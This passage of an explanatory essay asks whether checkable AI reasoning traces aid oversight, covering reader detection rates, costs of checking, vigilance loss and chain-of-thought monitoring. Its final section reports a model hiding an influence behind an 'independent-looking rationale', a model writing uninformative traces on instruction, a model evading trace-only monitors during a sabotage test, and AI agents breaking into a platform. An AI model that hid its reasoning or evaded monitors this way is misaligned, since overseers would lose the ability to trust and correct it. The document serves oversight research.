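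A proof can also satisfy a verifier without being correct. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that reinforcement learning made model judges better at grading proofs but no more precise on problems with a final answer. They concluded that the judges often reward good style or procedure rather than valid mathematics. A prover trained against such a judge could learn to imitate that style or procedure without learning to write valid proofs.

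### Sharing the work with a weaker model

Another approach replaces the verifier with a weaker model that helps write the solution. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a strong model and a weak one write a solution together, using a coin toss to choose which model wrote each word. Only the strong model learns, and it earns a reward if the joint solution reaches the right answer, so it does better if it writes text that the weak model can continue. Yu and colleagues, who tested rewards for self-contained traces, also used a second model, but that model only read the finished text.

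West and colleagues used small Llama 2 models on school arithmetic. The stronger model had learned to write its calculations in a notation with double angle brackets, which the weaker one did not use. Within 20 training updates, the share of its solutions with this notation fell from 99% to zero, although the reward did not explicitly target notation. It remained more accurate than the weaker model.

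In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried the method on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its partner was a frozen copy of itself from before training. In the test, the two took turns line by line. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right. The middle row is for a model trained with a strong penalty for drifting from its original way of writing.

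| Training | Alone | With the partner | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Outcome reward and penalty for drift | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, while the penalty for drift lowered it by more than five. The partner was also better at predicting the next word of the tandem-trained model's solutions. So a model can stay close to a weaker partner's way of writing with little or no measurable loss of accuracy, at least when the partner starts out as its equal.

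Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the partner may succeed without understanding the text, for example by correcting errors or reasoning independently. Roytburg and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B also suggest that a model that can continue a solution may still miss its mistakes. To find out whether tandem training improves checking, researchers would need to plant errors in solutions from both kinds of model and count how many the partner, or a person, finds.

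## Why does checkable but wrong reasoning matter for oversight?

A reader who can check a model's steps can catch some of its wrong answers, find where the reasoning failed and correct it. A less accurate model can therefore be safer to use than a more accurate one, if its errors are much easier to find. This advantage disappears if readers miss too many errors, raise too many false alarms or believe the text without checking it.

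A customer who reads the three-pack trace, for example, can find and fix the rounding error, while one who sees only "$27" has to trust it or redo the calculation. Redoing this sum takes seconds, but redoing a tax return may take days, and many people couldn't do it at all.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which evidence of a problem has to be available and a person has to notice it. A reasoning trace may contain plenty of evidence that a bare answer lacks, but the reader still has to notice it.

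### Counting uncaught errors

Suppose a reader checks every answer, and someone redoes each one that the reader flags. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *d* the share of its wrong answers that the reader flags. The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is then

uncaught errors = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

A less accurate model can leave fewer errors uncaught if its errors are easier to detect. A model that is 95% accurate gives 5 wrong answers per 100, and a reader who detects 20% of them misses 4. A model that is 90% accurate gives 10 wrong answers per 100, but a reader who detects 80% of them misses only 2.

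The ranking reverses if the reader detects less than 60% of the less accurate model's errors, because more than 4 of the 10 then get through. It can also reverse when the reader's work is counted. The table uses invented figures to assume that reading a trace takes one minute, that redoing a problem takes ten minutes and always gives the right answer, and that the reader wrongly flags 10% of right answers.

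| What the overseer does | Uncaught errors per 100 answers | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 95% model's answers unread | 5 | None |
| Checks the 95% model's traces | 4 | 205 minutes |
| Checks the 90% model's traces | 2 | 270 minutes |
| Redoes every problem | 0 | 1,000 minutes |

Checking the 90% model's answers takes 100 minutes of reading and 170 minutes of redoing 8 wrong answers and 9 right ones. This leaves three fewer errors than accepting the 95% model's answers unread, which works out to 90 minutes for each error prevented. Redoing every problem would prevent two more errors but take about six more hours for each.

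The best choice therefore depends on how much harm an error does. If the harm is equivalent to less than 90 minutes of work, the overseer should use the more accurate model and not read the traces. If it is between 90 minutes and six hours, the more checkable model is better. Above six hours, people should solve the problems themselves. Checking the 95% model's traces is never the best choice here, because the reader finds so few of its errors.

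False alarms make checking worthwhile in fewer cases. If the reader wrongly flags 30% of the 90% model's right answers, checking its traces is the best choice only when an error wastes between about 2.5 and 4.6 hours. Above a false alarm rate of about 47%, either accepting everything or redoing everything is always better than checking.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

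### How many real errors do readers catch?

The detection rates above are invented, but Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), measured real ones for language models acting as readers. They collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 hard physics questions, and planted no errors. Physicists checked most of the solutions and labelled the first false step in any that had one. Two language models debated the labels for all the solutions, and the lead author settled the disagreements. In total, 107 solutions contained an error.

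Eight other models then looked for errors without seeing the correct answer. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. The table shows the average and two individual readers.

| Reader | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 62% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash would leave the fewest errors uncaught, but only because it flagged almost everything, so someone would have to redo nearly all the work. Fable 5 missed about a quarter of the faulty solutions but rarely flagged a correct one, so it would save far more work.

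The readers found it harder to locate an error than to notice that there was one. On average, they named the exact first false step in only 26% of the faulty solutions. Some of these failures reflect disagreement over which step that is. In a pilot study, two human annotators chose the same step only 43% of the time. Even so, someone who receives a flag often can't rely on it to know where to start correcting the solution.

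Another 24 solutions had a right answer but at least one false step. In 22 of them, the error did not affect the conclusion, for example because the model corrected it or it concerned a side remark. In the other two, the argument failed and the model reached the right answer by luck. In one, the question was how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the frequency of a certain resonance. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the *amplitude* falls. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

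Flagging such a solution wastes the time of someone who wants only the answer, but it can warn someone who plans to use the model on similar problems. A count of uncaught wrong answers does not measure this benefit.

### Readers who cannot check the steps

When readers can't judge the steps, a trace may simply persuade them. Palod and colleagues tested this by asking high-school graduates to judge answers to problems that most of them could not solve. They assigned the participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw one addition: a raw trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer.

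| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw a raw trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted right answers much more often. By this measure, raw traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as arguments on both sides did.

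In Palod and colleagues' data, false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. It was 47.3% with the answer only and 41.9% with a raw trace. Yet they report that traces increased false trust. They also call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", because they say these texts raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support this for raw traces.

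The differences are also uncertain. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the rise in accepted right answers with a raw trace would be about 2.2 times its standard error. The fall in accepted wrong answers with arguments on both sides would be about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Raw traces did not help people catch errors, which is the most important result for oversight. Participants rejected 46% of wrong answers with or without a trace. Traces did reduce false alarms, with the share of right answers that participants rejected falling from about 40% to 25%. If readers catch 46% of errors, the 90% accurate model from the earlier example would still leave 5.4 errors uncaught per 100 answers, more than the 5 that the 95% accurate model would leave with no review.

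After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Splitting the responses by this rating shows the danger of persuasion more clearly. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rating of the raw trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
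| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, so finding it helpful was hardly any evidence that they could tell whether the trace was right. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

The experiment was a hard test because participants lacked expertise and spent only about 20 minutes on the eight problems, which left little time to work through a raw trace. An expert with an hour might do much better. Still, many people ask language models for help because they can't solve the problem themselves. Planted errors misled models in a similar way, making them abandon right answers they had reached on their own.

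Giving readers arguments against an answer may not solve this problem, because those arguments may not identify a real mistake. In the paper's example, a correct solution to an integral correctly calculates one part as 1. The argument against it is that the answer would be different if that part had been −1. Such warnings might remind people to be careful, but a reader who can't do the integral still can't tell whether they apply.

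### When errors become rare

As models improve, each error takes more work to find. The table uses the same invented costs as before and assumes the reader always detects 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones.

| Model's accuracy | Uncaught errors per 1,000 answers | False alarms | Work per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 90 | 34 minutes |
| 95% | 10 | 95 | 59 minutes |
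| 99% | 2 | 99 | 4.3 hours |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 100 | 42 hours |

Even a consistent reader would eventually spend a week of work on each error caught. Real readers may also become less likely to notice errors they rarely see.

The best measurements come from a different task, finding cancerous cells in microscope images. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students did this. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

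When 10% of the cells were cancerous, groups of seven missed more of them than individuals did. If each person misses cancerous cells more than half the time, a majority vote will usually miss them too. Having several people check each AI reasoning trace could fail in the same way if errors are rare and the checkers all expect the trace to be sound.

Some of this change in behaviour is reasonable. A reader who knows that 99% of traces are sound should want stronger evidence before flagging one, and will make fewer mistakes overall that way. But minimising total mistakes treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If an error could cause serious harm, the reader should keep flagging doubtful traces even when most of the flags turn out to be wrong.

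Another possible cause is that the reader believes the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by giving seven of their model readers solutions with wrong answers and labelling those answers "known to be correct". The readers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no reference answer.

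The false label made readers accept errors they could find without it. In 177 cases, a reader had named the exact faulty step when it had no answer to compare with. With the false label, it accepted the solution in 98 of them. Even Fable 5, a strong reader, flagged 83% of the faulty solutions without an answer but only 19% with the false label. The researchers did not test whether a model's reputation for accuracy has a similar effect, but it also gives readers a reason to assume that the answer is right.

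Repeated success can also make people less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular user of generative AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

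A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. When the tests had failed in the previous task, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. But those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants fixed 39% of hidden defects before seeing a failed test and 40% after. They were also checking code rather than a reasoning trace.

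Fewer errors can get through even when the detection rate falls, if accuracy rises enough. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, uncaught errors increase only if the detection rate falls from 80% to below 60%. Above 98% accuracy, fewer than 2 errors per 100 answers can get through even if nobody checks them. But the remaining errors may be the serious ones, or the hardest to see. In OpenAI's prover-verifier game, for example, the wrong solutions became subtler as training went on.

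Organisations can make errors seem less rare to readers. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. Some images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the rest, where the true share was still 20%. But they also raised more false alarms.

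Asking for probabilities worked better than asking for yes-or-no verdicts. With 20% of cells cancerous throughout, majority votes by groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other users estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous, and the researchers used the images with known answers to correct for systematic underestimates. The groups' corrected averages missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy ones.

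An overseer could do something similar with traces by mixing in some with known faults, asking readers how likely each trace is to contain an error, and giving them feedback on the faulty ones they were given. None of this has been tested on reasoning. The planted faults would have to resemble the errors the model makes, or readers would learn to look for the wrong things.

### Valid steps and bad intentions

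Overseers also read traces to find out whether a model intends to do something harmful, which is a different task from checking its reasoning. A trace that correctly explains how to copy protected files would pass a check of its steps but should alarm a monitor. The three-pack trace fails that check but shows no sign of bad intentions.

An argument written after the model reaches its answer can be enough to verify that answer, but it may be useless or misleading to a monitor trying to find out what led the model to act. According to Emmons and colleagues, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the trace must contain that reasoning in a form the monitor can read.

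*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes five conditions for successful monitoring. The model must need the trace for complex reasoning, the trace must be readable and faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must reveal more than the model's actions alone. A reader can check a proof even if it is unfaithful or the model could have solved the problem without writing anything.

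A clean trace is therefore stronger evidence for an answer than for good intentions. If every step of a complete argument is valid, the conclusion is true. But a model may have a harmful plan that it didn't write in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that harmless-looking traces can create a false sense of safety, especially on tasks that the model can do without reasoning in words.

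OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives examples of this problem. In one test with health questions, OpenAI changed the task in a way that influenced Astra's answers. The trace gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale" and hid the influence. A doctor could check the medical argument in such a trace, and perhaps find it sound, without learning what had influenced the answer.

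Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning traces. OpenAI asked several models to follow an instruction about their traces, such as avoiding certain words, while solving a problem. Among traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When told not to reason about a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A monitor could learn nothing from that trace about how Astra reached its answer, although the trace contains no argument that could mislead a reader.

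Monitoring can still be valuable. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its trace monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Monitors can also use evidence other than the trace. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated version of its systems, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that saw only the trace, but almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also saw its actions.

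Efforts to make answers easier to check could make monitoring harder. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that if developers reward a model for writing valid steps, its trace may reflect its real reasoning less faithfully. The paper doesn't rule out such training, since it could also lead models to reason in safer ways. A developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour, but would have to measure both to know whether it had made that trade.
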